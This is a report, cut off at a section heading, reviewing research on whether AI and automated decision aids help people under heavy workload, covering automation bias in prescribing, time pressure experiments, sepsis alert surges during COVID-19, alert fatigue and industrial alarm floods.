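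Parmar and Silpasuwanchai measured how far each negotiated deal was from the best that the two sides could have reached together. AI support reduced this distance more as the number of issues grew, by 0.09 payoff units with one issue, 5.5 with three, 8.9 with five and 12.4 with seven. If seven issues count as the peak and one as the normal level, nearly all of the benefit was at the peak. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and time pressure with support, especially in the more complex negotiations.

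The order of the tasks is a serious weakness. Every participant completed four negotiations without support before seeing the displays, because people couldn't have negotiated as if they had never seen them. Practice could explain some of the improvement, and perhaps some of the widening gap too, since there is more to learn in a seven-issue negotiation than in a one-issue negotiation.

Nobody was waiting for these negotiations to end, either. The length of each conversation would matter in a surge, but the paper contradicts itself about how support affected it. The results section reports that support substantially shortened conversations as complexity rose, while the discussion says support made them longer. The experiment therefore supports the idea that AI can help most when a case is hardest to keep in one's head, but it can't show whether the same displays would help someone who has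 other people waiting.

### Air traffic controllers with a second screen

Air traffic controllers face both problems, because each extra aircraft adds work and could conflict with the others. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, tested 16 certified American controllers in realistic simulations at two traffic levels. The controllers worked with paper strips, electronic strips that indicated conflicts, or a fuller tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out a new route before ordering it. All were new to the tool.

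The design suits the question well, but the results are less encouraging than those of the joke experiment. Heavier traffic and more automation both increased controllers' workload. When they used the full tool in heavy traffic, they were less aware of what was happening in their airspace. Willems and Heiney concluded that the tool's benefit in light traffic no longer made up for its drawbacks in heavy traffic.

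Willems and Heiney attribute this to how two controllers divide the work in a sector. The radar controller directs the aircraft. The data controller uses the tool to plan ahead and helps the radar controller when needed. In light traffic, the data controller had time to use the tool and discuss detailed plans with the next sector. In heavy traffic, the radar controller needed help immediately, and the data controller couldn't give it while looking at the tool. Willems and Heiney expected that the tool would probably go unused when traffic was heaviest unless the two roles changed. Controllers also trusted the tool least in heavy traffic, even though its algorithms were the same throughout.

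The harm is clearer in awareness and workload than in performance. When the expert observers saw performance differ between conditions, they rated controllers better with more automation and with less traffic. The controllers also used the paper strips out of long habit but had to think about every step with the tool, so a year of practice might have changed the result.

Load made people rely more on the advice in one experiment and less in the other. I think the most likely reason is that using the advice finished the job in only one of them, and the same factor would probably matter for any aid.

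The joke button became more attractive as the queue grew because one click produced a finished recommendation. The conflict tool didn't complete any work, and it gave the data controller one more thing to consider when a colleague wanted help with something else.

### When the aid is wrong

Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, varied both the quality of the advice and how busy people were. Their 16 volunteers worked at a Federal Aviation Administration research centre but had no experience of managing traffic flow. They had to choose the best route for aircraft around storms. The aid recommended one or more routes, and participants could check the likely results of any route before choosing. To raise the workload, the researchers limited their time and gave them two other jobs, monitoring the airspace and keeping a log.

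At low workload, the aid's reliability made little difference. Participants had time to compare the routes themselves, and they found better ones when the recommendation was poor. At high workload they relied on the aid more, and poor recommendations lowered their scores. A test in a quiet week could therefore make a bad aid look nearly as good as a reliable one. These results compare poor advice with good advice, so they don't show whether poor advice is worse than none.

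The benefit of training also depended on workload. Half of the participants learned how the aid arrived at its recommendations and when they could trust it. This made no difference to performance at low workload, but the trained group did better at high workload. Knowing when to trust the aid seems to have replaced some of the checking they no longer had time to do.

Bad advice can also hurt the performance of experienced controllers. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave fully qualified controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When it worked reliably, they performed better and reported less mental workload. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and controllers were better at detecting one particular conflict without it. The main finding is about reliability, not traffic levels, and the failure result is based on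 a single conflict. Still, it shows that an aid may cause qualified people to miss a problem they could have found themselves. Woroch and colleagues' results suggest that heavy traffic would make this worse, though their participants were novices doing a different task.

### From a joke queue to a hospital

Most people in these experiments were new to the work, the aid or both. Those who recommended jokes were probably mostly students, since the questionnaire asked for their major. They had no professional judgment to weigh against the algorithm's, and a large database has an obvious advantage in guessing a stranger's sense of humour from four ratings. An experienced nurse might overrule bad advice faster than they did, or might follow good advice more slowly. The controllers had expertise but were unfamiliar with the tool. In most real surges, the staff on duty will have both expertise and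 familiarity with the tool, and these experiments provide little evidence about them.

Small samples also limit the air traffic results. A study of sixteen people can detect a large interaction between load and assistance but could easily miss a moderate one. In *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, Claudatos crossed two traffic densities with two levels of automated support, using data from only eight retired controllers. With so few participants, a null result would give a control centre almost no reason to rule out an effect.

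The five rounds of joke recommendations also took only 25 minutes, whereas the harm that Kc and Terwiesch associated with overwork in hospitals followed hours or days of high load. Tired people might default to the advice even more, or they might stop opening it. Each participant in the joke experiment also faced the same arrival rate throughout, so the experiment did not include a change from quiet to busy. Hospital staff form their habits on ordinary evenings and bring them into the surge. If they have only used the software with time to spare, they may still deliberate over every recommendation when the waiting room fills up. Practice in a simulated surge might help, but these experiments did not test that.

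A bad joke leads to a few cents of lost pay at most, and no rework returns to the queue. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, rework can use up most of the time that AI saves, so the speed gain in the joke experiment is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for medicine. The gain also came from people who increasingly accepted the advice without much thought, which is the behavior of concern in experiments on missed AI errors.

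Today's AI differs from these aids in ways that make it both more and less useful to busy people. It is much more capable, so more workplaces can have the equivalent of the superior algorithm. But it often produces a paragraph or a full draft, and a discharge letter takes longer to judge than the title of a joke. It is also harder for staff to learn how good it is. Keppler told the University of Michigan that people build trust in generative AI slowly, by finding out what it does well, and that its constant changes and inconsistency make this hard. If a hospital switches to a better model in December, its staff could be slower in January because they have gone back to checking everything.

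## Do people catch fewer AI errors when they are overloaded?

The people recommending jokes gained speed by accepting good advice without much thought. To find out what happens when such advice is wrong, researchers give people an aid that fails at points the researchers know about, and count how often people notice.

### Watching a system while doing other work

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine checked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves.

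The routine's reliability stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing its failures than people with the alternating one. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well whether the reliability varied or not. They could evidently see the failures, so the other tasks must have drawn their attention away.

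Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, argues that manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, and that people give more of it to the manual tasks. They have less reason to keep checking automation that has behaved the same way for 20 minutes than automation that keeps changing. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of the same process. It found both in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not cure complacency.

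If this account is right, people will catch fewer errors during a surge, because a surge adds manual tasks. But the experiment compared one task with three, and a triage nurse on an ordinary evening already has many more than one. Much of the complacency may therefore be present before the surge begins, and the experiment doesn't show how much worse it would get if another ten patients arrived.

### Dangerous prescriptions that the software missed

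*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) came closer to testing this. The researchers asked 120 senior medical students in Australia to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine invented patients. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. In a third of the cases, the software correctly warned about it. In another third, the software failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one instead. In the remaining cases, the alerts were off. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and to always check the built-in drug reference.

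Simple cases had three medicines, while complex cases had eight and more patient history to compare them against. In some simple cases, the software interrupted students while they were reading about a drug, and they had to calculate a dose before they could continue.

| | Alerts off | Alerts correct | Alerts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescribed the dangerous medicine** | | | |
| Simple case | 46% | 8% | 79% |
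| Simple case with interruption | 55% | 8% | 79% |
| Complex case | 48% | 9% | 75% |
| **Left out a safe medicine** | | | |
| Simple case | 3% | 4% | 69% |
| Simple case with interruption | 6% | 1% | 59% |
| Complex case | 13% | 10% | 64% |

Automation bias was large, but neither complexity nor interruptions made it worse. In simple cases, students missed 46% of the dangerous medicines when they knew nothing was checking their work, and 79% when they thought the software was checking it. Wrong alerts added 33 percentage points to the misses in simple cases and 27 in complex ones. Lyell and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Goddard in which family doctors also didn't follow wrong advice more often in harder cases.

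Lyell and colleagues suspect that their complex cases were not different enough from the simpler ones, since students without alerts missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines in both. They also note that half-finished orders stayed on the screen, which made it easy to resume after an interruption. They had recruited only enough students to detect a 25-point difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect of load.

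Another likely reason is that students could take as long as they liked. According to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019), a later analysis of the same experiment, students took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds on a simple case and 5 minutes 25 seconds on a complex one. Clinicians with a full waiting room can't spend twice as long on a complex case.

Even with unlimited time, students checked each medicine less thoroughly in complex cases. When they used the drug reference, they spent about 34% of their time reading it in simple cases and 20% in complex ones. At the median times, that is roughly 18 seconds per medicine in simple cases and 8 in complex ones. They were just as likely to open the entry they needed to identify the dangerous medicine, so they seem to have skimmed more rather than skipped it. When the alerts were wrong, 46% of participants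 missed the dangerous medicine despite having opened that entry.

An earlier analysis of the experiment, summarised in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, found that students who missed a dangerous medicine had experienced a lower mental load than those who caught it. This is probably because checking takes mental effort, and the students who missed the error had done less checking. If a hospital surveyed its staff after a busy week, the people who said the software had made their work easier might therefore be those who had stopped checking it.

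### What time pressure does

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had people prescribe medicines to sick aliens under time pressure by working through a set of logical rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the case (advice first). Others gave their own answer, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer (advice second). A smaller group had no AI, and a fourth group got a random mixture.

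In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without on-screen timers. One timer counted down the shift. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per patient and turned red when it ran out, with no other effect. A second-best medicine scored half a point.

| | Seconds per patient | Average score | Followed wrong or second-best advice |
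|---|---|---|---|
| **No timers** | | | |
| No AI | 63 | 58% | – |
| Advice first | 48 | 74% | 51% |
| Advice second | 65 | 75% | 37% |
| **Timers** | | | |
| No AI | 41 | 59% | – |
| Advice first | 39 | 72% | 56% |
| Advice second | 56 | 75% | 42% |

With timers, participants followed bad advice about five percentage points more often, which could have been chance. The larger change was in speed. Without timers, participants shown advice first took 15 seconds less per patient than those without AI. With timers, they took only two seconds less, because the group without AI sped up by 22 seconds without scoring worse. The time saved therefore fell by about 13 seconds per patient, though times in the small group without AI varied a lot. Showing advice second protected best against bad advice, but it was slow. With timers, participants in that group would have earned about 4.0 points in a five-minute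 shift, compared with 4.3 without AI and 5.5 with advice first.

In the first experiment, people who had worked a shift with timers unexpectedly stayed fast when the timers disappeared, which made it harder to compare work with and without timers. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked for 20 minutes either with timers throughout or without them. This time, people who got advice first followed bad advice significantly more often under time pressure. They were also faster than the other groups with AI and about as accurate.

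If hospital staff also keep their hurried habits after a surge, comparing the surge with the following week would underestimate the effect of load, because staff would still be working partly as they did during the surge.

Some people were much more prone to over-reliance than others. In the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues could predict from people's behavior in the first ten minutes who would follow a lot of bad advice in the last ten. In the group that got a mixture of formats, people who relied less on the AI scored higher than both the AI alone and unaided people, while those who relied on it more did not. A department-wide average could hide the fact that a few people miss most of the AI's errors.

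When the pressure comes also matters. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long people could study a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion and how long they had to decide afterwards. The effect of extra time beforehand depended on the task. People with more time afterwards were more likely to follow the AI, the opposite of what one would expect if time pressure always increased reliance on it.

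A possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters, which is stronger when people are hurried. If the AI's advice comes first, it becomes the anchor, and time pressure keeps people close to it, as in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment. People who have already answered are anchored to their own answer and need time to be persuaded by the AI's. During a surge, a nurse who sees the software's triage category before meeting the patient may therefore be more likely to accept its errors, while one who has already chosen a category may be more likely to ignore a useful correction.

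Time to reconsider can also help people reject bad advice. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people were less likely to accept advice blindly when they had enough time after receiving it. This need not contradict Cao and colleagues' result, because people with more time could accept more good suggestions and fewer bad ones, which a combined total would not show.

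### Less time or more to lose

A surge can make mistakes more serious as well as reduce the time available. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) compared these two kinds of pressure. In the study, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. A correct decision earned 50 cents. For a third of the reviews, a wrong decision also cost 80 cents. For another third, participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the 50 cents.

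When they had money to lose, participants spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. People are right only about 55% of the time on this task, so it may have offered too little information for more thought to help much. An experienced doctor might use the extra time better. But in the invented emergency department, even 6% more time per patient would push load above 1 on the surge evening.

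The time limit did more harm, and accuracy fell slightly. Participants averaged 20 seconds per review with the limit and about 30 without it, and they typically left ten seconds of the allowed time unused. One participant said they "just went with" the AI's decision in the timed cases, and Haduong and Smith conclude that people relied on the AI more when timed.

Greater reliance on the AI explains only part of the result, because it would lead people to accept more good advice as well as more bad advice. The time limit made participants who saw an explanation of the AI's answer less likely to correct their own mistakes when the AI was right, and less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, so they had become worse at telling good advice from bad. This was clearest with written explanations from ChatGPT, which had improved people's use of the advice when there was no time limit.

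Ten participants said they came to trust the AI because it had agreed with their first few judgments. Agreement with someone who is right 55% of the time is weak evidence that the AI is accurate. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2025), about pathologists, uses the term "false confirmation" for cases where an AI repeats a person's mistake and so strengthens their belief in it. The paper suggests that time pressure may make the resulting bias worse. Asking people to answer before they see the AI's answer does not protect against errors that they and the AI share.

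A busy emergency department has both kinds of pressure, but Haduong and Smith did not combine them. High stakes might stop people from rushing, or might lead them to take longer over the first few patients and then have to rush the rest.

### Misses and false alarms

When the software misses a problem, staff lose no time at that moment, but the patient may be harmed if nobody else finds it. Staff will find many of the missed problems if they examine every patient as carefully as they would without the software, but few if they have come to treat the absence of an alert as an all-clear. In simple cases, the students in Lyell and colleagues' study found 54% of the dangerous medicines with the alerts off, but only 21% when the software was on and gave no warning.

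A false alarm takes time even when a clinician handles it perfectly. Suppose the software in the invented department wrongly flags one patient in ten, and a clinician needs two minutes to rule out the problem. That adds 12 seconds to the average patient's treatment. The average wait then rises by about 20 seconds on the ordinary evening and about 18 minutes on the surge evening.

False alarms are common when the condition is rare. If 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, software that flags 90% of them and 10% of everyone else will produce 18 correct flags and 98 false ones, so a clinician who responds to a flag will usually find no sepsis.

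People may also follow a false warning, which saves the two minutes but can harm the patient. In the prescribing experiment, students left out a safe medicine that the patient needed in about two-thirds of the cases where the software wrongly warned against it.

Designers can usually reduce false alarms by raising the software's threshold for flagging a patient, but it will then miss more cases. Doing this in a surge would recover some of the 18 minutes, but clinicians would have to find more of the seriously ill patients without an alert, on the evening when they have the least time to look.

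### Is it sensible to lean on the AI under pressure?

Following more bad advice during a surge is not necessarily a mistake. Under Bartolucci and Vivo's checking rule, a reviewer should let more errors through when the queue is long. Several of these experiments offer some support for relying on the software.

In the alien task, the AI alone would have scored 70%. When hurried people received its advice first, they scored 72% and spent 39 seconds on each patient. Accepting every recommendation immediately would have lowered their accuracy by two percentage points but let them treat several times as many patients, so by that standard they relied on the AI too little.

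In Goddard's experiment, too, advice corrected more decisions than it spoiled. Patient Safety Solutions reports that it corrected a wrong decision in 13.1% of cases and turned a right one into a wrong one in 5.2%. The advice therefore helped overall unless a spoiled decision did more than two and a half times as much harm as a corrected one prevented.

In the prescribing results, correct alerts cut misses in simple cases from 46% to 8%, and wrong ones raised them to 79%. If students relied on the software to the same extent whatever its accuracy, it would reduce misses overall as long as it caught more than about 47% of the dangerous medicines, or about 41% in complex cases. This calculation leaves out the safe medicines that students dropped because of false alarms. A good system could easily exceed these thresholds and still make its users worse at finding the errors it misses.

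Other results are harder to explain as a sensible use of limited time. Haduong and Smith's participants could have taken ten more seconds without losing the bonus. Many of Lyell and colleagues' students had already taken the time to open the right drug entry but still missed the danger described in it. Swaroop and colleagues' participants kept hurrying after the timers were gone, although practice with the puzzles could explain some of that speed.

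An invented example shows what researchers would have to record to tell the two apart. An AI answers yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 90. Anyone who rejects its answer gives the opposite one.

| Reviewer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, checks everything | 88 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 91% | 95 |
| Busy, checks the riskiest cases | 89 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 94% | 94 |
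| Busy, accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 90 |
| Busy, rushes every check | 82 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 88% | 86 |

The reviewer who rushes every check agrees with the AI least and makes the most mistakes. A manager who looked only at agreement rates would think this reviewer was the most independent on the team. Agreement can also rise, as it has among some radiologists, because people have chosen their checks well or because they have stopped checking, and a manager can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

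Even separate counts of right and wrong answers would not show whether people accepted everything as a sensible response to the queue or because they misjudged the AI. Researchers could ask people to estimate the AI's error rate and compare their estimates with the true rate. They could also raise the penalty for a missed error while keeping the queue the same length. People who had deliberately traded accuracy for speed would then check more, especially in riskier cases, and would increase their checking again once the queue cleared, while people acting out of habit or panic might do neither.

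A hospital could collect some of this evidence itself by adding old cases with known AI errors to training sessions on busy and quiet days. It would need many such cases, because if staff caught 14 of 20 errors on quiet days and 11 of 20 on busy days, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The way staff check AI advice may also affect how well they check it under pressure. Hou and colleagues describe a simulated cardiac emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still completed well-rehearsed checklist actions, but communicated less well and remembered less of the case afterwards. Lyell and colleagues told their students to "always double check", an instruction that leaves people to decide each time what to look at and for how long. Staff might be more likely to keep up a short, rehearsed step on a busy night, such as reading out a drug's contraindications before prescribing it,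 although the paramedics in the simulation were not checking an AI.

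## What happened when alerting systems met real surges?

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs. It needs quick treatment and is easy to confuse with other conditions, so many hospitals use software to watch for it. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model after the health-record company Epic Systems released it in 2018. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, updated it every 15 minutes, and alerted staff when the score reached a threshold chosen by the hospital. Hospitals were using the model when COVID-19 caused a surge in early 2020.

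### Fewer patients and more alerts

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020. They aligned the data by the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They used a threshold of 6 for every hospital and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
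|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35% and daily alerts rose by 43%. Patient numbers fell first, because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and alerts rose a week or two later.

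Some of the rise in the last column came from having fewer patients. If the cancellations had removed only patients who would never have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have raised the figure to 14%. The rest of the increase, from 14% to 21%, came from 410 additional alerts a day.

The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study and headed the committee that oversees such tools there, said in University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the alerts had reached levels that "felt untenable" to the nurses.

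The average increase looks modest, from about 40 alerts a day per hospital to 57. If a nurse needed five minutes for each alert, the extra work would be less than an hour and a half per hospital per day. But the average includes small hospitals where the share of patients with alerts barely changed or fell, while it rose at most large ones. An alert can also lead to blood tests and a call to a doctor, which take much longer than five minutes. The counts are of alerts the model would have produced under one common rule, so staff may have seen more or fewer, and at Michigan they saw none after the pause.

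Wong and colleagues did not measure staffing, how nurses responded, or what happened to patients, so their data are not enough to judge whether pausing the alerts was the right decision.

### Why a surge sets off more alerts

The patients who filled the hospitals were sicker than those whose operations had been cancelled. More than a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed a transfer to intensive care or died, according to research that Wong and colleagues cite. Many of the additional alerts may therefore have correctly identified patients in danger.

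Other alerts may have resulted from dataset shift, in which a model becomes less accurate because its current patients differ from those in its training data. Epic built the model before COVID-19 appeared. The 2021 study did not compare the alerts with diagnoses, so it can't show how much of the increase in alerts came from sicker patients and how much from a less accurate model. Even correct alerts might have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not work on viruses.

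A surge would produce more alerts even if its patients were no sicker than usual, because these models issue alerts most often just after a patient arrives. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of the Epic model at three hospitals near Boston. In a patient's first two hours, 13.6% of predictions reached the alert threshold, compared with 2% to 3% later. If a third more patients arrive in an evening, staff should expect about a third more of these early alerts.

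In the invented emergency department, false flags on one patient in ten added about 18 minutes to the average wait on the surge evening. If the surge also doubled false flags to one patient in five, they would add about 43 minutes. In the 24 hospitals, the share of patients flagged more than doubled, although not all of those alerts were false.

### The second version of the model

Several research groups found that the original model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it. One likely reason is that it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and an alert is of little use once a doctor has ordered antibiotics. Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own patients' data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

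In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. Depending on the health system, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for version 1. Version 2 was better at every site, but staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within the next 12 hours.

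Some of the model's weaknesses would probably matter more in a surge. In a patient's first hour, version 2 can't make reliable predictions without a blood count. At the University of Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and had no blood count yet, so the researchers had to exclude them. The paper gives patient volume as one reason hospitals differ in how quickly they get these results. If crowding delays blood tests, the model won't be able to make reliable predictions for more of the new arrivals.

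The model is also worst at distinguishing sepsis among the sickest patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports on almost six months in which version 2 ran in the Mass General Brigham hospitals without staff seeing the scores. When a patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 95% of the time if triage nurses had rated both as less urgent, but 74% of the time if they had rated both as needing immediate attention. Flags can still be right more often among the sickest patients, because more of those patients have sepsis (18%, against 0.1% of the less urgent group). In a surge of very ill patients, a larger share of alerts could therefore be correct even as the scores became a worse guide to whom to see first.

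Dutta and colleagues looked for changes in accuracy from week to week and found none, but they collected their data between March and August, so they missed the winter. A hospital that wants to know how the model performs when its beds are full would have to sort its own scores by occupancy.

Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting them for a few hours after each one. In the four-system comparison, an eight-hour mute would have cut alerts substantially without making the remaining ones more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that muting made the model's predictions worse. When they counted every prediction separately, there were 24 false alerts for each true one, and the model ranked pairs of patients correctly 62% of the time. With an eight-hour mute, the share of pairs ranked correctly fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is probably because patients who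 develop sepsis often trigger a false alert earlier in their stay, which then mutes the later true alert. These hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients, which would probably have improved its accuracy.

### More alerts or more patients

A surge can bring more alerts for each patient, more patients for each clinician, or both. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the two using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community health centres in and around New York. These clinicians received 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

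Clinicians' acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference to the acceptance rate.

If the 30% figure described cause and effect, adding reminders would eventually reduce the number that clinicians act on. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. With a fourth, acceptance would fall to 14%, and the clinician would act on only 0.56. The clinicians in the study received a median of 3.2. However, the study compared different clinicians, not the same clinician's busy and quiet visits, and those who received many reminders may have differed in other ways.

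Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert. They followed six new reminders from the month each was introduced. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients. That drop probably occurred because many of these patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The results are more consistent with people ignoring alerts because too many are uninformative than because the alerts have become familiar.

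The finding on workload has little bearing on surges, because a yearly total can't be used to detect them. If a doctor sees 20% more patients in one month and the usual number in the other eleven, the yearly total rises by less than 2%. A part-time doctor who works two very busy days a week may also have fewer visits in a year than a full-time colleague who is never rushed. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions and acknowledge that this could have hidden an effect.

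### Responses by the hour

Researchers can't tell whether crowding makes people ignore alerts unless they record how busy the department was when each alert appeared. They rarely do this, even when they have the data.

*Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2020) examined 102,887 drug alerts in a large South Korean emergency department. Doctors overrode 64% of them. The records included the time of each alert and each patient's arrival time and length of stay, which is enough to calculate how many patients were in the department at each alert. The paper breaks down overrides by the doctor's seniority, the patient's complaint and the type of drug, but not by crowding.

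In the same study, doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most urgent patients and 69% for the least urgent. They seem to have saved their attention for the patients who needed it most, as the children's intensive care teams did when they shortened their discussions of less ill patients. A surge of very sick patients might therefore make doctors more responsive to each alert, unless there were too many alerts.

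Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) came a little closer to measuring time pressure in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*. They watched staff on three heart wards in an English hospital prescribe during ward rounds, when a team moves from bed to bed, and at other times. Staff overrode 69% of 199 alerts and were less likely to act on some of them during rounds. But time pressure may not explain that difference, because ward rounds differ from other work in many ways besides pace.

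Staff accounts provide more direct evidence. *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* (Lazzarino, Borek and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 22 nurses and consultants in three English hospital trusts and observations of some of their colleagues at work. A nurse who responds to emergencies on the wards said that when staff are "really, really busy things also get missed". Several people in two of the trusts said heavy workloads delayed their response to sepsis alerts. No junior doctors took part, although alerts may be most useful to them.

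The interviews also suggest that crowding delays data entry. Staff sometimes take a patient's measurements and enter them later, which delays any alert that depends on them. Busy staff may also treat a patient before recording the treatment, so the records can show a delay in care that never happened. In one example, the notes showed that a patient received antibiotics about an hour before the officially recorded time. A study that used these timestamps to compare busy and quiet periods would exaggerate the harm done by crowding.

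An emergency consultant at one trust found alerts helpful at busy times. The consultant said that he or she used to look after six patients and now had 60, too many to check in person, and that the electronic list, with its alerts, gave a good idea of where the danger was. That trust's alert is an icon that changes colour on the patient list and never interrupts staff. In the trust where staff complained of alert fatigue, the sepsis alert also popped up on the wards whenever someone opened or closed a patient's record.

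The best evidence that alerts can help during a pandemic comes from a randomised trial in Saudi Arabia. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes how 45 wards in five hospitals switched on a sepsis alert, five wards at a time, every two months. Before then, the software calculated the alerts but hid them from staff. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and some of the wards took COVID-19 patients. The alert used a simple clinical score instead of machine learning. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024), significantly fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts. In Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis screening decreases mortality*, a physician objects that the published article never discusses whether the effect was large enough to matter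 clinically.

For most of the trial, alerts were visible in some wards and hidden in others. Comparing the two groups' death rates at the peak of each COVID-19 wave, and also between waves, would come close to directly measuring how much the alerts help during surges.

### Alarm floods in control rooms

Industrial operators had run into the same problem decades earlier. A control room monitors thousands of temperatures, pressures and valves, and most alarms are silent on a normal day. But one fault can trigger hundreds of alarms within minutes, which engineers call an alarm flood.

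The best-known British case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the Health and Safety Executive's summary of its official investigation, a severe electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant that morning. Operators shut down most of the affected units but kept one running. The control system showed the outlet valve on one of that unit's vessels as open when it was shut, and liquid hydrocarbons kept flowing into the vessel. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could escape only through the pressure relief system to the flare, which burns off waste gas. A pipe there failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded about five hours after the disturbance began.

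The operators had hours to find the blockage, but their screens gave them no overview of the process. HSE concluded that too many alarms had made their response less effective. The two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to the investigators' full report. HSE also blamed poor maintenance, a change to the plant that nobody had assessed for safety, and the attempt to keep the unit running.

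Among the lessons in IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, is that a plant should have no more alarms than its operator can effectively monitor. In 1999 the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, an industry body, put numbers on this in a guide known as EEMUA 191. In steady operation, an average of one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, while more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. The guide has a separate scale for the first ten minutes after a major upset:

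| Alarms in the first ten minutes | Assessment in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable, unless several need a complex response |
| 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
| More than 100 | Excessive, and operators will probably stop using the alarms |

These are benchmarks for designers, not legal limits. Hospitals could most usefully borrow the separate scale for upsets, because an alarm system can meet the everyday target all year and still overwhelm its operators during an upset, when they most need it.

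### Which alerts staff can absorb

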